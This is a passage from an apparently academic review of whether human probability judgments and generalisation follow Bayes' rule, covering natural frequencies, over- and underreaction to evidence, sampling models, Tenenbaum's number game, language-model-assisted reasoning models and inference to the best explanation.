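In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that much of the difficulty comes from how experimenters present the numbers. One of their problems asked for the probability that a woman who tests positive in breast cancer screening has cancer. Some participants read the usual percentages, in which 1 per cent of women have breast cancer, 80 per cent of those women test positive, and 9.6 per cent of women without cancer also test positive. Others read the same information as counts of people, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage called natural frequencies. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have cancer, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8 per cent.

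Across 15 such problems, people reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of cases with probabilities and in 46 per cent with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that the format helps on average, although many people still fail. The success rates in their full analysis, which they published the following year, were lower than Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's: about 4 per cent with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies. (*Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* gives a typical range of 10 to 15 per cent for probabilities, based on earlier reviews.)

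Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought that the human mind had evolved to learn from counts of cases, because our ancestors met events one at a time and never saw percentages. A simpler explanation is that counts make clear which group is part of which and leave less to calculate. The 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is, so there is no need to multiply by the prior. McDowell and Jacobs's results fit the simpler explanation better, because the advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when both formats came with pictures, and when part of the calculation was already done in both versions of the problem.

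Most adults cannot apply Bayes' rule to written percentages, and about three quarters fail even when the numbers are given as counts. People therefore lack a general ability to apply the rule to whatever numbers they read, though they might still handle evidence well when they collect it themselves.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a game. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the others half the time. A player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then says which one is biased. The 46 people who finished 100 games each identified it in about 61 per cent of games. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and a player who followed Bayes' rule and pressed the best button every time would get 67.8 per cent. People therefore achieved about five sixths of the possible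 improvement over guessing.

Errors in estimating probability matter less in the game than in Edwards's experiments with bags, because players only have to pick the most probable button. Someone who gives that button a probability of 0.6 when it should be 0.9 will still pick it. Conservatism therefore doesn't hurt their results, and players can do well in the game even if they estimate probabilities poorly.

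### How people can react both too little and too much

One way to reconcile conservatism with base-rate neglect is to measure separately how much weight people give to the prior and to the evidence. Odds make this easy. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Economists often fit people's answers with a version that raises each part to a power:

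posterior odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ

If a and b are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. In Edwards's experiment the prior odds are 1 to 1, so a makes no difference. An answer of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, implies that b is only about 0.32. In the taxi problem, an answer of 0.80 means that a is 0 and b is 1. Someone who ignores the prior and also gives the witness slightly too little weight, with b at 0.8, will say 0.75, which is still far above the correct answer of 0.41. So people can underweight both the prior and the evidence, and whether they seem to overreact depends on how far the two disagree.

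But this cannot fully explain the overreaction, because people also overreact when the prior is 50:50. In a 2019 review, the economist Daniel Benjamin concluded that people mostly infer too little from evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, attribute this conclusion to the kind of evidence used in earlier experiments. Benjamin listed over 500 experimental conditions in which people saw a signal favouring one of two possibilities, and the signal was equally reliable whichever possibility was true. The signal was correct at least 60 per cent of the time in every condition.

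In a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues report an experiment with 500 people that included much weaker evidence. A computer picked one of two decks of cards at random. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had equally many more spades. Participants saw the exact composition of both decks and one card from the chosen deck, then said how likely each deck was. The correct answer ranged from 0.505 to about 0.95. The researchers measured the strength of a card by the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and a simple formula fitted the average answers well:

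perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table shows what this formula implies.

| Correct posterior | Answer according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.511 |
| 0.55 | 0.565 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 |

People overreact to cards that justify a posterior below 0.64 and underreact to stronger ones. They treat the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they are, but this changes their answer by less than one percentage point. In the wet lawn example, wet grass is nine times as likely after rain as without it. Under the formula, a credence of 0.20 in rain would rise to only 0.55, instead of the 0.69 given by Bayes' rule.

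Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way to change their minds but have only a rough impression of how far. They therefore combine that impression with an expectation of how strong evidence usually is, so weak evidence seems stronger than it is and strong evidence seems weaker. As expected if this is right, people who did better on a short test of careful thinking made smaller errors in both directions, and so did people with more practice at the task.

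The formula does not fully explain Edwards's result. It gives about 0.90 if we treat his twelve chips as a single piece of strong evidence, but most people say 0.8 or less. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people pay too little attention to how many signals they have seen, which would lower the answer further.

They also looked for the same pattern where people had more money at stake. Nobody knows the correct posterior for a football match, so they used a property that all Bayesian credences have. On average, the squared change in credence equals the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p) and p is the credence. Before anyone looks at the lawn, for example, uncertainty about rain is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After looking, credence in rain rises to 0.69 or falls to 0.03. Uncertainty falls by 0.085 on average, and the average squared change in credence is also 0.085. If credences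 move more than this property predicts, people are overreacting, and if they move less, people are underreacting.

The data covered more than 20,000 sporting events and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. The probabilities implied by prices moved too much long before the outcome, when a day's news usually reveals little, and too little near the outcome, when news is more informative. This makes it less likely that the card results are due to low stakes or an unfamiliar task. But market prices also depend on traders' attitudes to risk, and time remaining is only a rough guide to how informative the news is.

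Whether people overreact or underreact to a signal depends on more than its strength. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people underreacted when they inferred what had produced a signal, but overreacted when they used the same signal to revise a forecast. According to *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people who ignore one feature of the evidence will overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but ignoring several at once can break this pattern.

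### The sampling account

Many Bayesians reply that we should expect these errors from a mind that approximates Bayes' rule. On the sampling account, people estimate a probability from a few examples. They may remember the examples, like the person who recalled wet mornings, or imagine them, like someone at a fair who pictures a few throws at a coconut. But small samples are unreliable. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it could take more than 25,000 samples to be almost certain that an estimate is within 0.02 of the true probability.

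If people simply reported the share of examples that fit, someone who remembered one successful throw would be certain of success. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people correct for this. In their model, a person who draws N examples, n of which fit, gives the estimate

(n + β) / (N + 2β)

The number β reflects the person's expectations about probabilities before drawing any examples. If β is 1, all probabilities seem equally credible at first. The formula then gives the same answer as Laplace's rule, so one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3. If β is 0, the formula makes no correction.

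The correction causes conservatism. With three wet mornings and β at 1, the possible answers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The average answer is then

N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β) = 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.2 ≈ 0.61

where P is the probability the samples come from. Every average moves towards 0.5, and moves further if the sample is smaller. Zhu and colleagues don't consider this a mistake, since the corrected answers are closer to the truth on average, provided that β is roughly right for the world the person lives in.

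Explaining conjunction errors requires another assumption. Checking whether an example fits two descriptions takes longer than checking one, so people may draw fewer examples when judging a conjunction. As an invented example, suppose that a person's underlying credences are 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.04 that she is a feminist bank teller, and that β is 1.

| Judgment | Underlying credence | Examples drawn | Average answer |
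|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 0.05 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.14 |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.04 | 3 | 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.2 ≈ 0.22 |

If the person draws new examples for each question, the conjunction will get the higher estimate about 70 per cent of the time. The assumption that people draw fewer examples for conjunctions has some independent support, because their estimates vary more for conjunctions than for single events, as expected with smaller samples.

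However, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between the two descriptions of Linda. Someone comparing them could easily use the same set of examples for both, and no set contains more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people make more conjunction errors when choosing than when estimating. They suggest that people remember only a summary of their earlier examples, and draw fewer examples when they don't have to give a precise number. This explanation is possible, but their experiments did not test it.

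### What the model predicts that rules of thumb do not

Representativeness can explain why people make a mistake about Linda, but it doesn't say how large the error should be or how errors on different questions should be related. The Bayesian sampler does. Suppose people estimate the probability that a random day in England will be cold, rainy, both, or at least one of the two. If they draw eight examples for each question and β is 1, every average answer is 0.8 times the underlying credence plus 0.1. In that case:

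- "Cold" plus "rainy" should equal "cold and rainy" plus "cold or rainy", because each side contains two of the added 0.1s.
- "Cold and rainy" plus "cold and not rainy" should exceed "cold" by 0.1, because the left side has one more.

By the rules of probability, both pairs should be equal. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already tested relations of this kind and found that, on average, people's estimates satisfied the first and violated the second in the predicted direction. They proposed a simpler explanation, that people count examples from memory without any correction but misread each one with a fixed probability d. This gives an average answer of (1 − 2d)P + d, which is identical to the Bayesian sampler's if d = β/(N + 2β). In the example, d is 0.1.

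Zhu and colleagues used conditional probabilities to tell the two models apart. They checked whether people's estimates of "icy if frosty", "icy if not frosty" and "frosty" imply a different probability of "icy" from the one people give directly. Costello and Watts's model predicts no difference on average. The Bayesian sampler predicts that the implied figure will be higher than the direct estimate for two rare events that usually occur together, and lower for two common ones.

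For example, suppose that 10 per cent of days are icy, 10 per cent are frosty, and 80 per cent of frosty days are icy. If d is 0.1, the sampler's average estimates imply a probability of about 0.23 for "icy", but its direct estimate is 0.18.

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students 40 questions about the weather, three times each. Half the questions were about a rare pair of descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", and half were about a common pair, "normal" and "typical". The researchers checked four relations of this sort for each pair. All four deviated upwards for the rare pair, and three of the four deviated downwards for the common pair, as the sampler predicts. The sampler also fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 students best, compared with 18 for Costello and Watts's model and 1 for simple counting. In another experiment, which asked 84 students about less closely related kinds of weather,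 it fitted the answers of 52 best.

The results were less clear when the researchers compared the models with the full spread of each person's answers. The sampler did better if people drew at most 17 examples. When larger samples were allowed, the two models did about equally well in the first experiment, and Costello and Watts's model fitted more people in the second. People also tend to round their answers to the nearest 5 or 10 per cent, which neither model explains.

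### Whether the sampling account can be refuted

A theory that explains errors as approximations can easily become too flexible. In its most general form, the claim that people approximate Bayes' rule by sampling is compatible with almost any error. Researchers can explain estimates that are too moderate by assuming that people drew few examples, and accurate estimates by assuming that they drew many. Choosing the sample size after seeing the answers has the same weakness as fitting a prior afterwards.

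Specific versions are much easier to refute, and some of the results above count against the basic Bayesian sampler as a general theory. Its correction moves average answers towards 0.5. If people start from the correct 0.41 in the taxi problem, the correction can't raise their average answer above 0.5, and it doesn't explain why so many people give exactly the figure for the witness's accuracy. It also predicts that people will underreact to weak signals, because an underlying credence of 0.55 produces a lower average answer, but people overreacted to weak signals in the card experiment.

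When participants in that experiment saw a card that was equally common in both decks, 96 per cent of their answers were exactly 50 per cent. People who judged this by drawing a few examples would give scattered answers. Zhu and colleagues accept that people may reason in other ways in artificial cases such as dice and coins, but then the theory needs an account of when people sample.

Augenblick and colleagues' theory is itself Bayesian, because in it people combine an uncertain impression of a signal's strength with a prior about how strong signals are. Two theories on which people approximate Bayes' rule therefore make different predictions about weak signals. An experiment can decide between them, but it could not show that all such theories are wrong.

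The sampler's successes also don't confirm that people are Bayesian in a strict sense. Zhu and colleagues point out that its correction assumes inconsistent priors. A person can't consistently regard all probabilities as equally credible for "cold and rainy", "cold and not rainy", and "cold". With consistent priors and equal sample sizes, people's average estimates would obey the rules of probability, and the errors the model is meant to explain would disappear. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people use one correction for everything because it is simpler. They also concede that Costello and Watts could change how their model handles conditional probabilities so that it makes the same average predictions as the sampler for every question in these experiments. The evidence that people count examples is therefore better than the evidence that they then apply a Bayesian correction.

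The basic model cannot produce effects of question order either. Zhu and colleagues expect to explain these by assuming that each example people think of influences the next, as when someone listing animals names several farm animals in a row. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea and applies it to confidence and response times as well as probability estimates. The extra assumptions make the theory more flexible, but it can also be tested against more kinds of data.

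The best tests would estimate the sample size from one kind of data and use it to predict another. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* offers a method for the first step, using the variation in people's repeated answers to estimate how many examples they draw. Researchers could do the second step by putting people under time pressure. If hurrying people reduced their samples from eight examples to three, with β still at 1, their average answer for an event with an underlying credence of 0.9 should fall from 0.82 to 0.74. The standard deviation of their answers for an event with a credence of 0.5 should rise from 0.14 to 0.17. If the answers became more scattered but no more conservative, the model would be wrong, unless its defenders could show independently that β had changed too.

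## Modelling studies of how people generalise from examples

People do badly when experimenters state the probabilities and ask for a posterior, but they rarely face that task in daily life. More often, they see a few examples and have to guess what else is like them. A child who hears a neighbour call two animals "dogs" must work out which other animals the word covers. Nobody states a prior or a likelihood here, so researchers testing whether people's guesses match Bayes' rule have to supply both themselves.

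To model how people generalise from examples, researchers list the hypotheses a person might consider and choose the priors and likelihoods. A computer calculates the posteriors and the prediction they imply for every question in the experiment. The researchers compare these predictions with people's average answers, usually by R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

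Griffiths traces the approach to the late 1980s, when the psychologist Roger Shepard used Bayes' rule to derive how any intelligent creature should generalise a property from one object to another. In 1990 John Anderson turned this into a general method, rational analysis, in which researchers identify the problem people face, derive the best solution and check whether behaviour matches it. The method works at Marr's computational level, so it tests whether people's conclusions match those of Bayesian updating, not whether their minds carry out the updating.

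### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some numbers up to 100 and rejects the others. They saw one or more numbers drawn at random from those the program accepts, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 test numbers.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and everything else close to 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they rated numbers by how close they were to the examples, and ratings fell below 0.5 for numbers more than two or three below the smallest example or above the largest.

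Many psychologists explained such results with two mental systems, one that applies rules and one that judges similarity. Tenenbaum's model produces both patterns with one calculation. Its 5,083 hypotheses are 5,050 ranges of consecutive numbers, such as 16 to 23, and 33 mathematical properties, such as being even, prime or a multiple of three. The model divides half of the prior probability equally among the properties and the other half among the ranges, giving more to ranges of medium size.

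The likelihood depends on how many numbers a hypothesis includes. If the examples are random draws from a set of s numbers, each has a probability of 1/s, so for n examples

P(examples | hypothesis) = 1/sⁿ

provided that the set includes them all. Otherwise the likelihood is zero. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100. A single 16 therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50 to 6, or about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. It would be a remarkable coincidence for four random even numbers all to be powers of two.

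The model predicts whether the program accepts a new number by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. A simple example has only four hypotheses, with equal priors: powers of two, square numbers, numbers ending in 6, and even numbers.

| New number | Probability after 16 | Probability after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 36 | 0.57 | 0.0002 |
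| 32 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

After one example, all four hypotheses are still possible, and the predictions are graded. The number 8 then eliminates the squares and the numbers ending in 6, and the size principle almost eliminates the even numbers, so the predictions look like those of someone following a rule. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple mathematical property fits, and many overlapping ranges do about equally well. The range from 16 to 23 has eight numbers and the range from 15 to 24 has ten, so the likelihood ratio is only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1, in favour of the smaller range. Adding up the predictions from these ranges gives probabilities that decline gradually with distance from the examples.

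The model's R² was 0.91, compared with 0.74 for a version without the size principle and 0.47 for one that always picked the smallest set containing the examples. Tenenbaum also tested how people extend a made-up word, such as "blicket", from one or three photographs to other objects. In that test the full model reached 0.98, compared with 0.83 for the version without the size principle and 0.76 for the smallest-set version.

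These results depend on which hypotheses the model includes. "Powers of two, except 4 and 32" covers exactly the four examples and makes them about five times as probable as "powers of two" does, so likelihood alone would favour it. People did not answer as if they believed this hypothesis, which is of the same sort as "all emeralds are grue". Tenenbaum left such hypotheses out because they are psychologically implausible. That is reasonable in a model of people, but it builds their preference for natural concepts into the model instead of explaining it.

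A larger test produced different results about which parts matter. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used a public collection of answers to 255 sets of examples, with at least nine people judging each number from 1 to 100. They measured the gap between model and people on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Version of the model | Average gap |
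|---|---|
| Standard, with half the prior on mathematical properties | 0.36 |
| Standard, with the prior and error rate fitted to people's answers | 0.30 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 |
| Picks the single most probable hypothesis | 0.60 |
| Ignores the prior and picks the highest likelihood | 0.66 |

People seem to weigh several hypotheses at once, since both versions of the model that use only one do much worse. But removing the size principle made hardly any difference. One likely reason is that Tenenbaum chose sets of four examples in which the principle has a large effect, whereas the larger collection includes many single examples, where it has much less. The principle may still be right for the cases Tenenbaum tested, but the evidence for it is narrower than an R² of 0.91 suggests.

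Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used a language model to propose concepts in English, such as "numbers around 20", from the examples. The system translated each proposal into code to see which numbers it covered, then weighted it by a prior and a likelihood. With 50 to 100 proposals, its predictions closely matched the average ratings of eight people. Ellis infers that each person might need only a couple of dozen proposals, which is far more plausible than checking 5,083 hypotheses.

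When the system proposed concepts without looking at the examples, the fit was poor, because there are too many possible concepts to find the right ones that way. The system used Bayes' rule to weigh the candidate concepts, but it needed another way to generate good candidates. How people generate them is a separate question about abduction.

### Generalising from one animal to another

Someone who learns that cows have a certain enzyme may think it likely that horses have it too. In 1990 Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed that the strength of such an argument depends on similarity and coverage. Similarity is how closely the animals in the premises resemble the animal in the conclusion. Coverage is how well the animals in the premises represent the category that contains all these animals, such as mammals. To calculate coverage, one finds each category member's similarity to the premise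 animal it most resembles, then averages the results.

In a simplified example, cows, horses and dolphins are the only mammals. Cows and horses have a similarity of 0.8, and dolphins have a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. If the premises mention cows and horses, the coverage of mammals is (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3, or 0.73. If they mention cows and dolphins, it is (1 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or 0.93. The theory therefore predicts that people will find a conclusion about all mammals more convincing when the premises are diverse, and Osherson and colleagues confirmed this.

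A Bayesian model can make the same prediction without a measure of similarity. In Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, the hypotheses are the possible sets of things that have the new property, and the prior comes from what people know about how those things are related. For an enzyme, the relevant knowledge is a family tree. In the world of three mammals, suppose the tree gives these priors:

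- all three have the enzyme: 0.3
- only cows and horses: 0.2
- only dolphins: 0.3
- only cows: 0.1
- only horses: 0.1

If cows and horses have it, two possibilities remain, and the probability that all mammals have it is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If cows and dolphins have it, only the first possibility remains, and the probability is 1. (A realistic prior would leave some chance that the enzyme evolved twice.)

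The Bayesian version has the advantage that other kinds of knowledge can supply the prior. Kemp and Tenenbaum describe four models that use the same rule of inference but are based on taxonomy, spatial layout, thresholds and causes respectively. Causes matter for a disease that spreads through food. If rabbits have it, foxes will probably catch it, but a disease in foxes is much weaker evidence that rabbits have it. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference alone. A threshold matters for a property such as being able to bite through wire. If a poodle can do it, an Alsatian almost certainly can, but the reverse inference is weak.

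Osherson and colleagues found that people often consider the argument from robins to all birds stronger than the argument from robins to ostriches. This is a mistake, because if all birds have a property, ostriches have it, so the second conclusion must be at least as probable as the first. Similarity and coverage explain the mistake easily, because robins are typical birds, so they cover the category well, but they are not much like ostriches. No Bayesian model whose answers are coherent probabilities can reproduce it, whatever its prior. As with Linda the bank teller, a Bayesian would need to add an explanation of how people estimate the probabilities.

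### Predicting everyday quantities

In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to make predictions such as a film's total earnings, given what it had made so far, or a man's lifespan, given his current age. They tried to avoid choosing the priors themselves by taking them from records of real films and lives.

If a person is equally likely to come across a film or a life at any point in its course, the likelihood of a particular point is 1/T, where T is the total length. This is the size principle again, applied to amounts. The best guess for T is the median of the posterior, and the rule for finding it depends on the shape of the prior.

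| Quantity | Shape of the real distribution | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Film takings, lengths of poems | Many small values and a few enormous ones | Multiply the amount so far by a constant |
| Life spans, running times of films | Bell-shaped | Near the average, until the amount so far approaches it, then slightly above the amount so far |
| Reigns of pharaohs, terms in the US House of Representatives | A peak at low values and a moderate tail | Add a constant to the amount so far |

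Suppose the prior for a film's total takings, T, is proportional to T^−1.5. Multiplying by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to T^−2.5 for totals above the present amount, and its median is 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6, times that amount. So a film that has taken $10 million should reach about $16 million, and one that has taken $60 million should reach about $95 million. The same rule would give absurd predictions for life spans, such as that a man of 60 will live to 95 and a boy of 10 will die at 16.

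The students' median answers followed these different patterns closely. They overestimated how long pharaohs reigned, but their predictions still had roughly the right form. Because the priors came from real-world data, this is stronger evidence for matching than the number game provides.

However, the medians may not reflect how individuals reason. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that a group of people who each remembered only a few cases could produce nearly the same pattern. Suppose someone remembers two relatives, who died at 71 and 84. They would predict that a man of 18 will die at 71, the lowest remembered age above 18, and that a man of 75 will die at 84. Each person's answers are crude, but different people remember different relatives, so the median over many people can look as if everyone knew the full distribution. This resembles the sampling account,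 except that nobody needs to combine a prior with a likelihood.

Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish tested this suggestion in 2009 by using each person's answer to generate that person's next question. Repeating this many times reveals what the person knows, and the two theories predict very different results. The answers were inconsistent with the version in which people remember only a few cases, which makes it more likely that individuals know a good deal about how such quantities vary. They may still not calculate a posterior, since someone who recalls more cases would also do well.

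### Building a model for each new situation

All these models can handle only the kinds of information they were built for. The number game's model can only answer questions about numbers, and a model that predicts film takings cannot take into account the news that the star has just been arrested, though people do so easily.

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose that people build a small mental model for each situation, containing only what seems relevant, and then reason within it by Bayesian updating. They tested the idea with short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. In one, Peyton loses three tug-of-war matches, each time with a different partner. Readers judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried in a particular match and who would win the next one. They answered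 each of eight questions by clicking five times on a scale, which let them show how unsure they were.

In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of how strength and effort affect results. In the second, 80 people got only a brief description and had to fill in the rest. In the third, 20 people read stories to which earlier participants had added a surprise, such as an energy drink or a pulled shoulder muscle.

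The computer system used Llama 3.1, a language model from the company Meta, to turn each story into a model. It worked as follows.

1. The language model translates the match results and the questions into code.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English, for example that strong athletes row faster.
3. It turns this description into a program that can generate imaginary tournaments at random, with strengths, efforts and results.
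4. The program runs many times, discards every tournament whose results differ from the story, and answers the questions from those that remain.

The last step, discarding the tournaments that conflict with the evidence, is Bayesian updating by brute force. It is the same operation as setting the dry-grass possibilities to zero in the lawn example. Wong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times for each story to simulate ten participants.

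In all three experiments, the system's answers agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. The same language model matched people's answers less closely when it answered directly or after reasoning in words, except in the biathlon stories, where it did about equally well. The difference was greatest in the third experiment, where the hand-built models of earlier research could not be used because they did not include energy drinks.

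The language model by itself tended to give surprising results too much weight. If an athlete who usually won lost once, it often rated the athlete as weak. If strong athletes win 80 per cent of their matches and weak ones 30 per cent, and both kinds are equally common, four wins make the odds that an athlete is strong (0.8/0.3)⁴, or about 51 to 1. One loss multiplies those odds by 0.2/0.7, which still leaves about 14 to 1, or a probability of about 0.93. People mostly treated a single defeat as a bad day, as the programs did.

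People reason well in these studies even though most people fail the breast cancer problem. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, argue that getting the numbers right and understanding what causes what are different abilities. For example, people who learn of one cause of an event generally become less confident of the others, as Bayes' rule usually requires when each cause would be enough on its own. They also cite a 2007 experiment with the breast cancer problem in which people neglected the base rate less when the text explained that harmless cysts cause false positives. On this view, some of the failures in the previous kind of experiment occurred because the problems gave people no causes to reason about.

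The sports study has several weaknesses. People's answers varied a lot, so it is not very hard for a model to agree with them as well as they agree with each other. The researchers gave the language model hand-written example programs for the other two sports, and it could not handle remarks such as "he was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until they supplied code for the order of events. The simulated participants also resembled one another more than real ones did, and their answers were smoother and less definite than people's. Llama 3.1 is now an old model, and Wong and colleagues expect stronger ones to answer better by themselves and to write better programs.

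### Whether the models could fit anything

In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian explanations "just-so stories". They complained that researchers can choose the hypotheses, likelihoods and priors after seeing the data, and too rarely compare their models with non-Bayesian ones.

The studies above give them some support. Tenenbaum put half the prior on mathematical properties, but the model fitted the larger collection of answers best with 90 per cent there. Ellis got the closest fit by adjusting the prior to people's ratings, and Kemp and Tenenbaum use a different structure for each kind of property. Tenenbaum compared the full model with two others, but both were reduced versions of it.

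However, this freedom is limited. Some prior can always match one answer to one question, but Tenenbaum's model had only two adjustable numbers and had to predict 30 ratings for each set of examples. Ellis tested the adjusted prior only on ratings that hadn't been used to adjust it, and an unadjusted prior from a language model already fit fairly well. Griffiths adds that researchers can test an assumed prior in a separate experiment, as Oaksford and Chater did with rarity in the selection task, or build models that learn their priors. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found each to be all one colour will guess the colour of a whole new bag from one marble. A model can learn that expectation from the earlier bags, though the researcher must still decide what the model can learn.

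Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in 2013 that researchers report the tasks on which people look Bayesian and leave out similar ones on which they don't. People are good at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall, for instance, but many wrongly expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. Marcus and Davis also argued that researchers choose the rule for turning posteriors into answers case by case. The choice of rule matters. In Bazigaran and Sohn's comparison, replacing a weighted average with the single most probable hypothesis made the model fit badly.

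Noah Goodman, Griffiths, Tenenbaum and others replied in 2015 that the choices were less arbitrary than this suggests, and that probabilistic models of thinking do not imply that people are optimal at everything. The second point is correct, but it means that a collection of successful models cannot show how often people's answers match Bayes' rule. To measure that, researchers would have to choose tasks without knowing how people perform on them. Wong and colleagues disclose that they dropped a fourth sport, synchronised diving, because participants seemed confused and disagreed widely. No model could have predicted those answers well, but confusion is also part of how people reason about unfamiliar things.

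Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected in 2011 to what they called "Bayesian fundamentalism", the practice of explaining behaviour by the problem people face while ignoring the mental steps they take. They compared it to behaviourism, which also tried to do without mental processes. They also argued that Bayes' rule does little more than tally evidence, so what is interesting about a model is mostly its hypotheses and priors, which researchers should treat as claims about the mind. The number game supports this point. The calculation is simple, and the model's predictions depend almost entirely on its list of hypotheses including "powers of two" but not "powers of two, except 4 and 32".

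Griffiths replies that Bayesian researchers increasingly propose such steps too. They borrow methods that computer scientists use to approximate Bayes' rule, then ask which would make the best use of limited time and memory. Ellis's model, with its couple of dozen proposals per person, is a theory of this kind, and so is the sampling account. The dispute over everyday predictions shows that such theories can be tested, because two accounts that fitted the same medians made different predictions about individuals.

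Griffiths also says that the rational solution can be useful even if people don't match it exactly, because the departures show where to look for other explanations. That is a sensible way to do research, but a model used like this can't also count as evidence that people are Bayesian, since it would be accepted whether or not people's behaviour matched it. In a 2023 critique of "pure" Bayesian cognitive science, the philosophers of science Vincenzo Crupi and Fabrizio Calzavarini trace its troubles largely to its reliance on rational analysis, and conclude that a modified Bayesian approach could still succeed.

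## Studies of how people find and choose explanations

The models of generalisation start from a list of hypotheses and use Bayes' rule to weigh them. Abduction involves both drawing up such a list and choosing from it, and researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. Much of the research on choosing concerns whether a hypothesis should get extra credence for explaining the evidence well, and whether people actually give it extra credence.

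### A bonus for the best explanation

Bayesian updating often favours the better explanation anyway, because a hypothesis that explains the evidence well usually makes that evidence probable. Some philosophers think this is not enough. Bas van Fraassen sketched a rule in 1989 that gives the best explanation a bonus, and criticised it. Igor Douven later made the rule precise and defended it:

posterior = (prior × likelihood + bonus) / (the same expression summed over all hypotheses)

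Only the best explanation gets the bonus, and hypotheses that tie for best share it. If the bonus is zero, this is Bayes' rule.

Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, compares the two rules using an urn that holds either two violet balls and one green or two green balls and one violet, each with a prior of 0.5. Someone draws a violet ball, which "mostly violet" explains better. The table uses a bonus of 0.1.

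| | Mostly violet | Mostly green |
|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Posterior by Bayes' rule | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Prior × likelihood, plus any bonus | 0.433 | 0.167 |
| Posterior with the bonus | 0.722 | 0.278 |

In Douven's version, the bonus goes to the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence so far. If the person puts the violet ball back and then draws a green one, both hypotheses explain the two draws equally well, so they share the bonus and each ends with a probability of 0.5.

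### Van Fraassen's objection and Douven's replies

Van Fraassen objected that the bookmaker in David Lewis's argument could exploit anyone who planned to update like this. In the urn example, the bookmaker needs only two trades. Before the draw, the person's credence that the ball will have the urn's majority colour is 2/3, so they will accept $66.67 for promising to pay $100 if it does. Whichever colour is drawn, the bonus raises this credence to 0.722, so they will then pay $72.22 to cancel the promise. They lose $5.55 whatever the urn contains.

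Douven replied in 1999 that the person could start with a different prior, chosen so that Bayes' rule gives the same posteriors as the bonus. Nobody could then exploit their updating. But Pettigrew shows that this prior conflicts with the known chances. Before the draw, the person would need a credence of 0.722 that the ball will have the majority colour, although only two of the three balls have it. Switching to the new prior without any evidence would also expose them to a sure loss.

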